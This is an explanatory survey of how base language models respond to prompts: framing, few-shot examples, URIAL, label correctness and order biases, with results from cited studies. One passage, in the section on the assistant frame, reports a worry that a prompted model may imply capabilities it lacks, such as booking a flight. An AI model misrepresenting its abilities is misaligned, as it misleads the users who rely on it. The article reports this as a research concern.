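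In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), instruction-tuned models largely matched human behavior when the prompt contained examples (few-shot) but fell short of it when the prompt contained none (zero-shot). The paper agrees with the researcher Andrew Lampinen that a zero-shot prompt can leave the intended task unclear to a model that has just learned to imitate a trillion tokens of very mixed text, and it therefore considers few-shot tests the better measure of competence. But it does not dismiss the zero-shot failures, because several studies had found that models of different sizes were insensitive to instructions. Chan and colleagues add that few-shot examples are an imperfect control, because the model may only be copying their format or the proportions of their answers.

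In other cases, ability is clearly the main problem. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could remove offensive words from a sentence when told to.

| Model size (parameters, approximate) | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

The largest GPT-3 followed this instruction about as often as its post-trained counterpart. Below that size both kinds of model mostly failed, so a lack of obedience can't fully explain the failures. Treating the prompt as evidence may also explain why GPT-3 did comparatively well here. A prompt that contains a sentence and a request to correct it looks like a half-finished editing task, and the corrected sentence is an obvious next part. A lone request to explain the moon landing could come from many more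 kinds of page.

### How little training it takes

If a base model already matches commands with responses, a little training on how to respond should be enough to make it obey. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the two base models on the responses from 1,030 instruction-response pairs, with the instructions removed. The resulting models won about 43% of comparisons with models trained on the full pairs, where 50% would mean equal quality.

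The developers of OLMo-7B did not deliberately include instruction data in its pretraining, so it probably learned the connection between requests and responses from ordinary documents. Llama-2-7B's results were almost the same, but this explanation is less certain for that model because its training data is not public.

Even training on a single kind of task helped. Models trained only to write poems from their titles won about 22% of comparisons, and they wrote recipes or biographies when an instruction called for them. With training on math word problems, Llama-2-7B won 23.7% and OLMo-7B won 30.3%. Training on chess games barely helped. On the evidence view, the model learns from poems and math solutions that the text after the marker fulfills a request, and the request then determines what kind of text it is. Training on chess perhaps lacks this effect because a chess record looks too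 little like an answer to a request in words.

Hewitt and colleagues then used no further training at all, instead adjusting Llama-2-7B's next-token probabilities with three hand-written rules. One slowly raised the chance of ending the text, one penalized repeated tokens, and one changed the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. The win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%.

None of the rules refers to the content of the instruction. The penalty on repetition may work partly because a list of further requests has to repeat many words. In the moon landing example, all four of GPT-3's lines start with "Explain" and contain "to a 6 year old". Making such lists less likely leaves more probability for other continuations, including an answer.

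### Base models that have seen instructions

Developers now often push base models more strongly towards answering commands by adding instruction data to mid-training, before post-training begins, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3. This data makes a command stronger evidence that an answer will follow. In the invented gravity example, adding 10,000 more chat transcripts with the same opening line would raise the chance of an answer from 31% to about 63% for the same prompt.

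Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured how often recent base models answer a question instead of continuing it. They gave six models 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output was in the form of an answer, regardless of its quality. This rate is the fraction *a* from above, measured separately. When the prompt contained only the question, the three Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, so Liu and colleagues called it a nearly pure base model.

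They also tried two templates, meaning fixed texts placed around the question. One, from the developers of DeepSeek-R1, describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant thinks about it and then solves it, with tags around the reasoning and the answer. It made the Llama and DeepSeek models answer more often. The other uses Qwen's chat markers and a request to reason step by step. On five math benchmarks, two Qwen base models gave the following average percentages of correct answers:

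| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four solved examples, then the question | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

On one of these benchmarks, MATH500, the 7B model solved 69% of the problems when given only the question, and none with the DeepSeek-R1 template. Anyone who tested it only with that template would have concluded that it couldn't do mathematics. The template caused the drop, but the scores don't show whether the model stopped solving the problems or just stopped presenting its answers in a form the scoring program could find.

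The instruction view doesn't explain this result well, because the template with the fullest explanation of the task did worst. A simple version of the evidence view doesn't explain it well either, since a description of an assistant who solves problems should make a solution more likely, as it did for the Llama and DeepSeek models. The evidence view has to add that what counts as good evidence depends on the particular model's training data. Qwen's developers used question-answer pairs in the pretraining of Qwen2.5-Math. Liu and colleagues could not inspect the data, but they suspect that the developers joined each question directly to its answer as plain text, which would make a bare question the most familiar opening.

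*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) similarly attributes the instruction-following ability of Qwen2.5 base models to the large amount of synthetic data in their pretraining, and warns that these models may not represent base models in general. Experiments on Qwen2.5 are therefore a poor test of what a model learns from ordinary documents.

Chan and colleagues accept that instruction data blurs the boundary between base and post-trained models, but argue that a difference remains. Pretraining text may include many correct answers, but nobody has removed the incorrect ones. In post-training, developers select examples for successful responses and mark them with a chat template. This difference is one of degree, and as selected solutions make up more of late training mixes, there is less reason to doubt that a base model's answer was meant to be correct.

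### A score of zero on tool tasks

In *ContractBench*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found a kind of request that no base model they tested carried out. Their benchmark has 33 tasks that require a model to use tools, such as a program that sends requests to a server. In one task, the model has to download a file from a web address that works only for a limited time and only if every character stays the same. Each model attempted every task three times, for 99 attempts in total.

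All ten models that Wang and colleagues classify as base models scored 0%, including the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Some models scored much higher after post-training. Qwen3.5-9B went from 0% to 56.6%, and Ministral-3-14B from 0% to 28.3%. They conclude that models acquire this ability during post-training and that larger-scale pretraining is not enough.

The zeros do not establish that, because every task requires tool calls, which are commands in a fixed format that other software can read and execute. Wang and colleagues explain that the base models lacked a chat template and a tool-call format and produced ungrounded text. The models failed before the benchmark could test whether they would respect a time limit or copy an address correctly. In the formula above, *a* was zero, so we cannot infer anything about *c* from the score.

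Several post-trained models also scored 0%, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3.5-4B and the versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, so a zero is not specific to base models. For these sizes of Qwen2.5, post-training made no difference to the score. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model had answered all 500 of the math questions from Liu and colleagues. Its training had evidently made an answer the likely continuation of a math problem, but had not made a tool call the likely continuation of a task description. Testing whether base models can do these tasks at all would require a prompt containing the record of a tool session already in progress.

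## Writing a document whose next part is the answer

Framing means presenting a request as part of a recognizable kind of document, such as the record of a tool session in progress. The prompt contains everything up to the point where the answer belongs and then stops. A good frame makes anything other than an answer unlikely to come next.

### Ruling out the other continuations

Reynolds and McDonell illustrate this with a translation prompt, "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. When GPT-3 fails on this prompt, it most often writes another French sentence. French texts usually have more than one sentence, and nothing in the prompt shows that the text ends there. Reynolds and McDonell then improve the prompt in steps.

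| Change to the prompt | Continuation it makes less likely | What can still follow |
|---|---|---|
| A line break after the French sentence | More French on the same line | More French, if the passage has several lines |
| "Translate this French sentence to English" | A second French sentence, since the heading announces only one | More French, though less often |
| Quotation marks around the French | More French in the same passage, which now has a visible end | Another quotation, if the passage is a dialogue |
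| "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it | French of any kind | Almost only a translation |

The first three changes are evidence about where the French ends. The label "English:" already starts the English part of the page, so a translation is likely to follow it in almost any document. One exception is a worksheet, where the label might be followed by a blank line for the pupil.

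Reynolds and McDonell tested the labels on a standard set of French sentences, using BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the word sequences it shares with a reference translation. With the larger of two GPT-3 versions, OpenAI's original prompt format scored 18.7 without examples and 27.9 with ten solved examples, while the two labels alone scored 33.3. With the smaller version, the original format scored 15.9 without examples and 25.1 with ten, and the labels alone scored 23.5.

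When the original format failed, GPT-3 often produced no translation. Instead, it wrote more French, or a row of underscores as if for a student to fill in. The average scores don't show how much of the improvement came from translating more often and how much from translating better. Reynolds and McDonell recommend that benchmarks report results both with and without the outputs that weren't translations, which would separate the two.

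### What common frames imply

Labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:" imply that the question is complete and that the answer will be about as long as answers on such pages usually are. A more specific label can rule out more continuations. *In-Context Alignment* (2023), an attempt to chat with the base version of Llama-2, ends its prompts with "Here's an example answer:". A blank is unlikely to follow that phrase, whereas a worksheet may leave one after "Answer:".

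Internet users write "TL;DR", short for "too long; didn't read", before a brief summary of a long post. In 2019 OpenAI added "TL;DR:" to the end of news articles, let GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, continue the text, and took the first three generated sentences as the summary. On ROUGE, a measure of the words and phrases shared with a reference summary, GPT-2 averaged 21.4 with "TL;DR:" and 15.0 without it, when nothing in the text indicated that a summary should come next rather than more of the article.

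The summaries were still poor. Three random sentences from the article scored 21.0, and its first three scored 31.6. GPT-2 often confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash. The hint changed the kind of text the model wrote, but it could not make a weak model summarize well.

In a program, a comment above a function describes what the function does. A prompt can therefore consist of the comment "returns the sum of the even numbers in a list" and the first word of a function definition. The comment has the effect of a command, but in the document it describes the code that follows.

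After an interviewer's question, readers expect the interviewee to answer in the first person, at conversational length and from experience. They also expect opinions and anecdotes, so an interview is a better format for asking what a job is like than for getting a list of its legal requirements.

A dialogue between a teacher and a student can specify several traits at once. Suppose someone wants explanations that are thorough and simple, and also wants to hear about any mistakes. If three separate requests each worked 80% of the time, independently, all three would work only about half the time. These traits usually occur together in texts about teaching, so evidence that the speaker is a teacher makes all of them more likely. Reynolds and McDonell also expect the traits to last longer because the roles keep reinforcing them, though they give this as practical advice and did not measure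 it.

### The assistant transcript as a frame

A conversation with an assistant is also a document, and you can write its opening. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's message. In each, a person asks for help and a polite, accurate assistant provides it. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations without tuning them for any test.

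The base model continued the transcript with the assistant's reply, then wrote the label that opens the human's next turn. The software treated this label as the end of the reply. Without that cutoff, the model would have continued with the human's turn.

In about 6,000 comparisons, people chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. A prompt with only one sample conversation seemed to do worse than one with the full set. Askell and colleagues left out models without a prompt, because these would rarely have kept to the dialogue format. The comparisons therefore suggest that a long prompt works better than a short one, but they don't measure how much better it works than no prompt.

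None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the prompt still improved the models' scores on a test of harmlessness. This fits the evidence view, since a character who is polite and careful in 14 conversations would probably not help someone build a bomb.

On Python programming tasks, models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better with the prompt than without it, while smaller models did worse. Askell and colleagues presume that the prompt confused them.

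Prompting a model with a text also differs from training it on that text. A model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt gives 64 a very high probability. A model fine-tuned on that list does not give 64 a high probability at the start of a new text, though it soon picks up the pattern if the counting continues. The prompt specifies what has already happened in the current document, whereas fine-tuning changes the model's prior, in the Bayesian sense, by making documents of that kind more probable in general.

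In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call a base model with such a prompt a rudimentary assistant. They stress that the model is still predicting text, and that the prompt makes helpful replies the most probable continuations.

Transcripts of AI assistants were rare on the web in 2021, but newer base models may have been trained on many, because their training text can include the output of other language models. For this reason, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares the older davinci-002 to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which is free of fallout. When a recent base model plays an assistant well, it may be reproducing a character that was common in its training text, so its success is weaker evidence that it can infer an unfamiliar character from the prompt.

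### URIAL

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, wanted to know how much of an assistant's behavior a prompt could produce. They had post-trained models answer 1,000 requests. At each position in an answer, they gave the base version the request and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the assistant's next token. For Llama-2-7B, the base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", or part of refusals and warnings.

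This agreement is partly a product of the method. At every position after the first, the base model was continuing an answer that an assistant had begun, and the opening of an answer strongly shapes what follows. Lin and colleagues found the largest differences near the start, where the base model had seen the least of the answer. They also note that the opening "Thank you for asking! The" was enough to make it answer fluently.

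The URIAL prompt has about 1,000 tokens and contains a description of the assistant and three sample questions, each with a friendly, well-organized answer. According to *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024), the description begins by introducing "a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant (you)". The prompt ends with the user's question, followed by an empty answer field.

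GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. These are the averages:

| Model | Base, simple template | Base, URIAL | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral-7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |

The style of the sample answers mattered. With plain-style examples, Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18. Lin and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly teaches a model an assistant's style, while its knowledge comes from pretraining. However, they expect that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may need further training.

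### Where prompted base models fall behind

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used MT-Bench to compare URIAL with post-training. In this test, each model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores both answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | Base with URIAL | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.11 | 7.20 |
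| Mixtral-8x22B | 7.71 | 8.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.13 | 8.00 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

The base version of GPT-4 scored below the base version of Mixtral-8x22B, which is surprising because the best assistant in the table was built on GPT-4. Most of the gap came from the follow-up questions, where base GPT-4 scored 5.04, compared with 7.96 on the first questions.

URIAL's examples may be the reason, because none of them contains a follow-up. They make the document look like a list of unrelated questions. Zhao and colleagues tested this by extending the three examples to two turns each. The follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 5.55 to 5.68 for Mistral-7B. The post-trained versions scored 7.73 and 7.21, so the missing follow-ups explain only part of the gap.

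URIAL's prompt also contributes less than the first results suggested. Lin and colleagues always chose the most probable token and penalized repetition. With these settings and no prompt besides the question, the Mistral-7B base model scored 6.61 on first questions, compared to 7.00 with URIAL. Always choosing the most probable token helps only if it leads to an answer, so an answer must already have been the most likely continuation for most of these questions. The repetition penalty probably helped too, as it did when Hewitt and colleagues adjusted Llama-2-7B's probabilities by hand.

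Zhao and colleagues then changed the parts of the prompt one at a time. Removing the description of the assistant made little difference. Keeping only the sample questions lowered Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score to 4.48, below the 6.25 it got without any examples. Keeping only the answers gave 6.83, close to the 6.95 it got with complete examples. A series of unanswered questions is evidence that another question will follow, while a series of answers makes another answer likely even without the questions. When the answers belonged to questions of a different kind, the score fell to 3.73.

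Adding good examples to the prompt improved the first-turn scores, but the gains stopped at about 10 to 30 examples. With fine-tuning, scores kept improving as the number of examples grew to 4,000. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a prompt can convey the style of a response but is too weak a signal for the model to benefit from many examples. A related explanation, based on the mixture formula, is that further examples can hardly change the posterior once the model is nearly certain what kind of document it is in. More examples also can't improve the answers in such documents, whereas fine-tuning can.

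Comparisons of base and post-trained models from 2026 often don't show whether a difference comes from the training or from the prompt format. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B wrote gibberish when its prompt used chat markers, so the researchers put its introspective questions after the words "Answer the following question. Question:" and kept the markers for the post-trained version. The word "philosophy" appeared in under 9% of the base model's outputs and 34% of the post-trained model's. As the paper acknowledges, the two models differed in format as well as training, and a base prompt with matching examples would have been a cleaner test.

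A similar problem affects measurements of variety. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, sampled ten responses per prompt from each stage of OLMo-2-7B. They measured how unpredictable a response remained when a model was given the other nine, weighted by how plausible the responses were. This score fell at every stage of post-training. But the base model received the prompts without any frame, so some of its variety may have come from answering the prompt in one run and listing further requests in another.

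*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) controls for format more carefully. Its prompts give the history of a dialogue, followed by an unfinished data record. The record's only field is named "decision", and the opening quotation mark of its value is already there, so almost nothing but a decision can follow. The study reports that base models have an advantage in this setting. It also includes base models with chat markers, post-trained models without them, and 14 other versions of the prompt.

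### What else a frame brings in

A frame makes a whole kind of document more likely, including features the prompt's writer didn't want. Suppose a dialogue begins with one speaker telling a second to be very thorough, explain things simply and point out any mistakes. Reynolds and McDonell warn that the result may be comedy, in which the second speaker finds fault with everything and grows increasingly exasperated. In fiction, such a list of demands often sets up a joke. This is one reason they prefer to introduce the speakers as a teacher and a student.

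Stories carry a similar risk, because they can continue without answering the question. Reynolds and McDonell wrote one about a machine that summons the best expert for any question, with gaps for GPT-3 to fill in. When the question was why the sky is blue, the expert correctly explained how air scatters light. Another question gave the function f(x) = x·x and asked for f(f(3)), which is 81. The machine summoned the mathematician John von Neumann, who stared at the narrator in silence, even when asked again.

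A silent genius makes a better scene than a line of arithmetic, but drama may not fully explain GPT-3's continuation. Once a line has appeared twice, a third copy becomes likely in almost any kind of text, especially at a low temperature. The story probably wasn't the reason GPT-3 failed to answer correctly, because the model also got this problem wrong when the prompt simply proposed solving it in steps.

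The assistant frame has side effects too. Askell and colleagues worry that a prompted model will imitate an honest assistant without being honest about itself, for example by implying that it can book a flight. Many assistants in ordinary text can book flights, so a transcript makes such a character likely even if the software cannot book one.

In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues measured how emphasis in a prompt shifts a model's judgments. They tested three small instruction-tuned models and no base models. In the first task, the model read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or leaves it open. The prompts were either neutral or emphasized one of these three relations. Changing the prompt changed the label for 24% to 57% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model.

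The shifts usually followed the prompt's emphasis. When the prompt stressed contradiction, Qwen3-4B recognized 97% of the contradictions instead of 81%, and Mistral-7B recognized 45% instead of 19%. Stressing uncertainty helped Qwen3-4B recognize undecided cases, but its overall accuracy fell from 86% to 75%.

In a second task, the models checked claims against a set of sentences and named the sentences they relied on. When the prompt stressed refutation, Mistral-7B detected 30% of the false claims, up from 11%. But it recognized only 38% of the true ones, down from 71%, and cited irrelevant sentences more often. On questions that required combining several facts, changing how the prompt presented the task had weaker and less consistent effects.

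Kim and colleagues used only a few handwritten prompts, so they could not fully separate the effect of an emphasis from that of its exact wording. Their results are also only indirect evidence about base models, because they tested models trained to follow instructions. Given that training, the instruction view explains the results at least as well as the evidence view does: a model told to look for contradictions found more of them.

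## What examples in a prompt tell the model

A prompt can show a task instead of describing it. Suppose a prompt contains a few film reviews, each followed by "Sentiment: positive" or "Sentiment: negative", and ends with a new review followed by "Sentiment:". A base model will usually write "positive" or "negative" next.

Few-shot examples like these can identify a task, format and genre the model learned in training, or they can teach it a new mapping from inputs to outputs. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) call these task recognition and task learning in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*.

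They define the difference by whether the pairing of inputs and labels matters. A model that only recognizes the task would give the same answer if it got all the inputs in one pile and all the labels in another:

p(answer | new input, input–label pairs) = p(answer | new input, inputs, labels)

A set of film reviews and the labels "positive" and "negative" are enough to show that someone is sorting the reviews by sentiment, even without showing which label goes with which review. The model can do that sorting from what it learned in training. But if the labels are "foo" and "bar", only the pairs of reviews and labels show which one means a good review.

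### How the evidence view covers both jobs

The evidence view directly predicts task recognition. Reviews with sentiment labels are far more common on some kinds of page than on others, so a few of them in a prompt make those kinds of page more probable. The theorem by Xie and colleagues covers this case, in which the right concept is among those that generated the training documents.

Task learning seems harder to explain, because no training document paired these reviews with "foo" and "bar". But many documents follow their own conventions, such as data files with categories 0 and 1, codebooks, and games with made-up words. A model can learn that such documents use their conventions consistently, so examples are evidence of what the convention is. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) takes this approach, describing adaptation to reversed or meaningless labels as Bayesian updating. Pan and colleagues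 also concede that task learning could be "an advanced form of 'task recognition'".

Suppose, for illustration, that 98% of pages with labeled reviews use the labels correctly 95% of the time, 0.1% reverse them equally often, and the remaining 1.9% assign them at random. A reader then sees a prompt in which every label is reversed.

| Reversed examples seen | Ordinary page | Reversed page | Random page | Chance that the next label is the true one |
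|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.302 | 0.111 | 0.586 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.406 | 0.591 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.000 | 0.899 | 0.101 | 0.10 |

A reader who sees unusual labels first suspects carelessness, then recognizes a rule as the examples accumulate. So labels can still matter under the evidence view, but an unusual mapping, like any rare task, takes more examples to convey.

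### Translation with and without examples

Reynolds and McDonell argued that the examples in a prompt mainly locate a task the model has already learned. Many people had taken the results of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, to mean that the model learned tasks from those examples. But a handful of sentence pairs can't teach anyone French, so a model that translates well after seeing them must have already known the vocabulary and grammar.

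If examples only locate the task, a good prompt without examples should work as well as one with them. Adding ten examples to the labels "French:" and "English:" raised the larger GPT-3 version's BLEU score only from 33.3 to 33.4. This is good evidence for one task and one pair of languages, but it does not show that examples never add anything, since OpenAI had reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples in its own format. Reynolds and McDonell could not rerun that test, and their scores for OpenAI's other prompts were lower than the published ones.

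### Do the labels have to be correct?

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested the effect of pairing inputs with their correct labels. They kept the inputs and the format of the examples but drew each label at random from the task's possible labels. Their six models had 774 million to 175 billion parameters, and they tested most of them on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 examples in the prompt. They used each model with two methods. The direct method picks the label that is most probable after the text, and the channel method picks the label after which the text is most probable.

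Random labels in the examples lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Prompts with random labels still did much better than prompts without examples.

Other changes lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of text, scores mostly fell by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with the direct method. They concluded that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the overall format, which amounts to task recognition. But GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, did not fit this conclusion well, because it lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong.

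Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that averaging over datasets had hidden large effects. For each of 17 classification datasets, they fitted a line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels. On average, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each additional percentage point of wrong labels, or about 31 points from all correct to all wrong. The slope was as steep as 0.8 on a hate speech dataset and close to zero on some others.

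The flat slopes mostly came from tasks that the models could hardly do even with correct labels. Wrong labels can't lower the accuracy of a model that is already guessing, so including such tasks in an average makes labels look less important. Yoo and colleagues also found that the channel method, which Min and colleagues used for many of their main results, is less sensitive to wrong labels than the direct method.

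Accuracy can also hide the effect of random labels within a single task. Suppose the reader from the table sees 16 examples, 8 of them labeled correctly. The page is then almost certainly random, so the probability that the next label is correct drops to about 0.50004. It stays above one half only because the page might still be an ordinary one. A scoring program that only checks which label is more probable would still mark the answer correct, even though the reader barely favors it over the other label.

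*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) therefore measured probabilities as well as accuracy. It tested Llama, Llama-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, using every number of examples that fit in the input. When a model could do the task, random labels almost always lowered the probability it gave to the correct answer. The largest model, Llama-2-70B, got worse on all nine tasks. The models also became less certain as random labels accumulated, as the reader in the example would. Accuracy often changed much less than the probabilities did.

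Given these results, the small losses that Min and colleagues found are less surprising. They measured accuracy-like scores, mostly with 16 examples and models below 20 billion parameters, and random labels do more harm in larger models and longer prompts. In their data, examples with random labels still helped a good deal, which supports task recognition but not the stronger conclusion that models ignore how inputs and labels are paired.

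### Reversed and meaningless labels

Pan and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets: one with correct labels, one with random labels, and one with numbers or letters in place of the labels and nothing else that named the task. With random labels, a model can rely only on task recognition, while arbitrary symbols require task learning.

With random labels, accuracy was about the same for all model sizes and numbers of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by around 10 points after eight examples. With arbitrary symbols, small models did poorly regardless of the number of examples, while large ones improved with more. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model did about as well with symbols as with the correct words. The improvement was slower on a harder task, deciding whether one sentence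 follows from another.

Reversed labels are a stricter test, because the model has to use the labels against their usual meaning. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, swapped the labels in the examples but not in the scoring, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%. With all labels swapped, text-davinci-002, an instruction-trained OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. PaLM, a base model from Google, went as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance. Instruction tuning had made them better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" but less likely to follow examples that labeled good reviews negative.

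Kossen and colleagues disagree with the claim that small models ignore reversed labels, because their smaller models changed their predictions too. But no model became as certain about reversed labels as about ordinary ones, and the gap eventually stopped shrinking as they added examples. Telling the model that the labels were reversed helped at first but made no difference later. The exact reader in the table would close the gap given enough examples, so this result counts against the idea that models weigh examples exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

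Kossen and colleagues also created a task that no model could have been trained on. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models which of the two had written each one. Nearly all the models did better than guessing. By Pan's definition, this is clearly task learning. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as learning a new skill only if the process that generated the examples lies outside those it met in training. By that standard the case is less clear, since the models may already have learned from chat logs and interviews to tell two writers apart by style.

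### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Researchers now mostly accept that examples both help a model recognize a task it already knows and let it learn a new one, and study how these two abilities interact. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, followed both abilities through pretraining and found that they compete, and that models with stronger competition learn less well from examples. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) looks for the attention heads responsible for each ability. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

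Researchers still disagree about how far small models can go against a label's usual meaning. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) compares the answers models give without examples to those they give after correct or reversed examples, and concludes that small models can't flip their labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all its models learned reversed labels to some extent, including some with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters. The papers may disagree partly because they use different standards, since a model can improve on reversed labels without fully adopting them. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which the labels in the examples override the meaning of the text.

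Researchers have also studied this question with images. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) gave current models, including Gemma-4 and versions of Qwen3-VL with up to 235 billion parameters, as many as 32 examples. Some were counterfactual, contradicting what the models had learned to expect. The examples can help models overcome these expectations, but all the prompts also contained instructions, so the results tell us less about what examples alone do to a base model.

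Examples do more than identify a task, at least in large models. But the meanings that words acquired in training affect the output too. The best evidence about base models still comes from models released in 2023 or earlier.

### Order and label biases

The order of examples in a prompt can change a model's accuracy, which shouldn't happen if the examples are independent pieces of evidence. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of four labeled film reviews with several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. For some models, accuracy was above 85% with one order and close to 50%, the level of guessing, with another. Order barely affected the largest GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews, but it still affected how accurately the model separated subjective from objective sentences.

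*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) traced much of this variation to three biases, mainly in versions of GPT-3. For each bias, we can ask whether a sensible person reading the same document would share it.

Majority label bias is a preference for labels that appear often in the prompt. In a test of factual questions with four examples, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the example answers, although repeating one was correct only 24.7% of the time. A sensible reader would also favor common labels, but less strongly. If three of four example reviews are positive, the next one is somewhat more likely to be positive, but that should decide its label only if the review itself is unclear.

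Recency bias is a tendency to predict labels that appear near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 labeled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although half of them were positive. It often did so even when the new review was enthusiastic. A human reader might suspect from the examples that the list is sorted by label and has just reached its negative part, but would drop that idea on reaching an enthusiastic review.

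Common token bias is a preference for words that are frequent in the training data. When sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common categories, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Someone who didn't know the categories were equally common would have some reason to expect the more familiar word, but not for an entry that is obviously about an artist.

Lu and colleagues also found that the best order for one model was often poor for another. The same order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next smaller one. Across all 24 orders, the rankings for the 2.7- and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05. If order mattered because of what it implies about the document, roughly the same orders should work well for models trained on similar text. They don't, which suggests that much of the effect is a quirk of each network.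 This fits the starting-condition view better than the evidence view.

A simple correction removes part of the bias. Zhao and colleagues replaced the new review with "N/A", which gives no evidence for either label. After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. They divided each label's probability for a real review by that label's probability for "N/A", then rescaled the results. A review that scored 60% positive would become slightly negative, because 0.60 ÷ 0.618 is less than 0.40 ÷ 0.382. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. Lu and colleagues found that it also helped when they varied the order of the examples, but large differences between the orders remained.

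Models also give more weight to recent examples when the rule changes partway through a prompt. Kossen and colleagues switched from ordinary to reversed labels, or the other way round, and continued until the prompt contained equal numbers of both. The models favored whichever rule came last. A human reader would probably do the same, since a document that has changed its convention is more likely to keep the new one than to switch back.

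### False examples

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied what happens inside a model when the examples are consistently wrong. They rotated the labels, so that every text about sport might be labeled "business", and tested 11 models on 14 datasets. With 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 65.5% with correct labels and 37.4% with rotated ones. Random labels lowered its accuracy by 15 points with 40 examples, far more than Min and colleagues had reported for 16.

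On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the specific wrong label assigned by the rotation about twice as often after 40 examples as it had without any, so it wasn't simply confused by the rotated labels.

Halawi and colleagues then read off a provisional answer after each layer of the network. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and rotated labels. After a certain layer, it kept rising with correct labels but fell with rotated ones. Using only the first 16 layers of GPT-J raised its accuracy with rotated labels to 47.7% and lowered it by only 1.5 points with correct ones. They also identified five attention heads that attend to similar earlier examples and copy their labels. Removing these heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and rotated labels on average.

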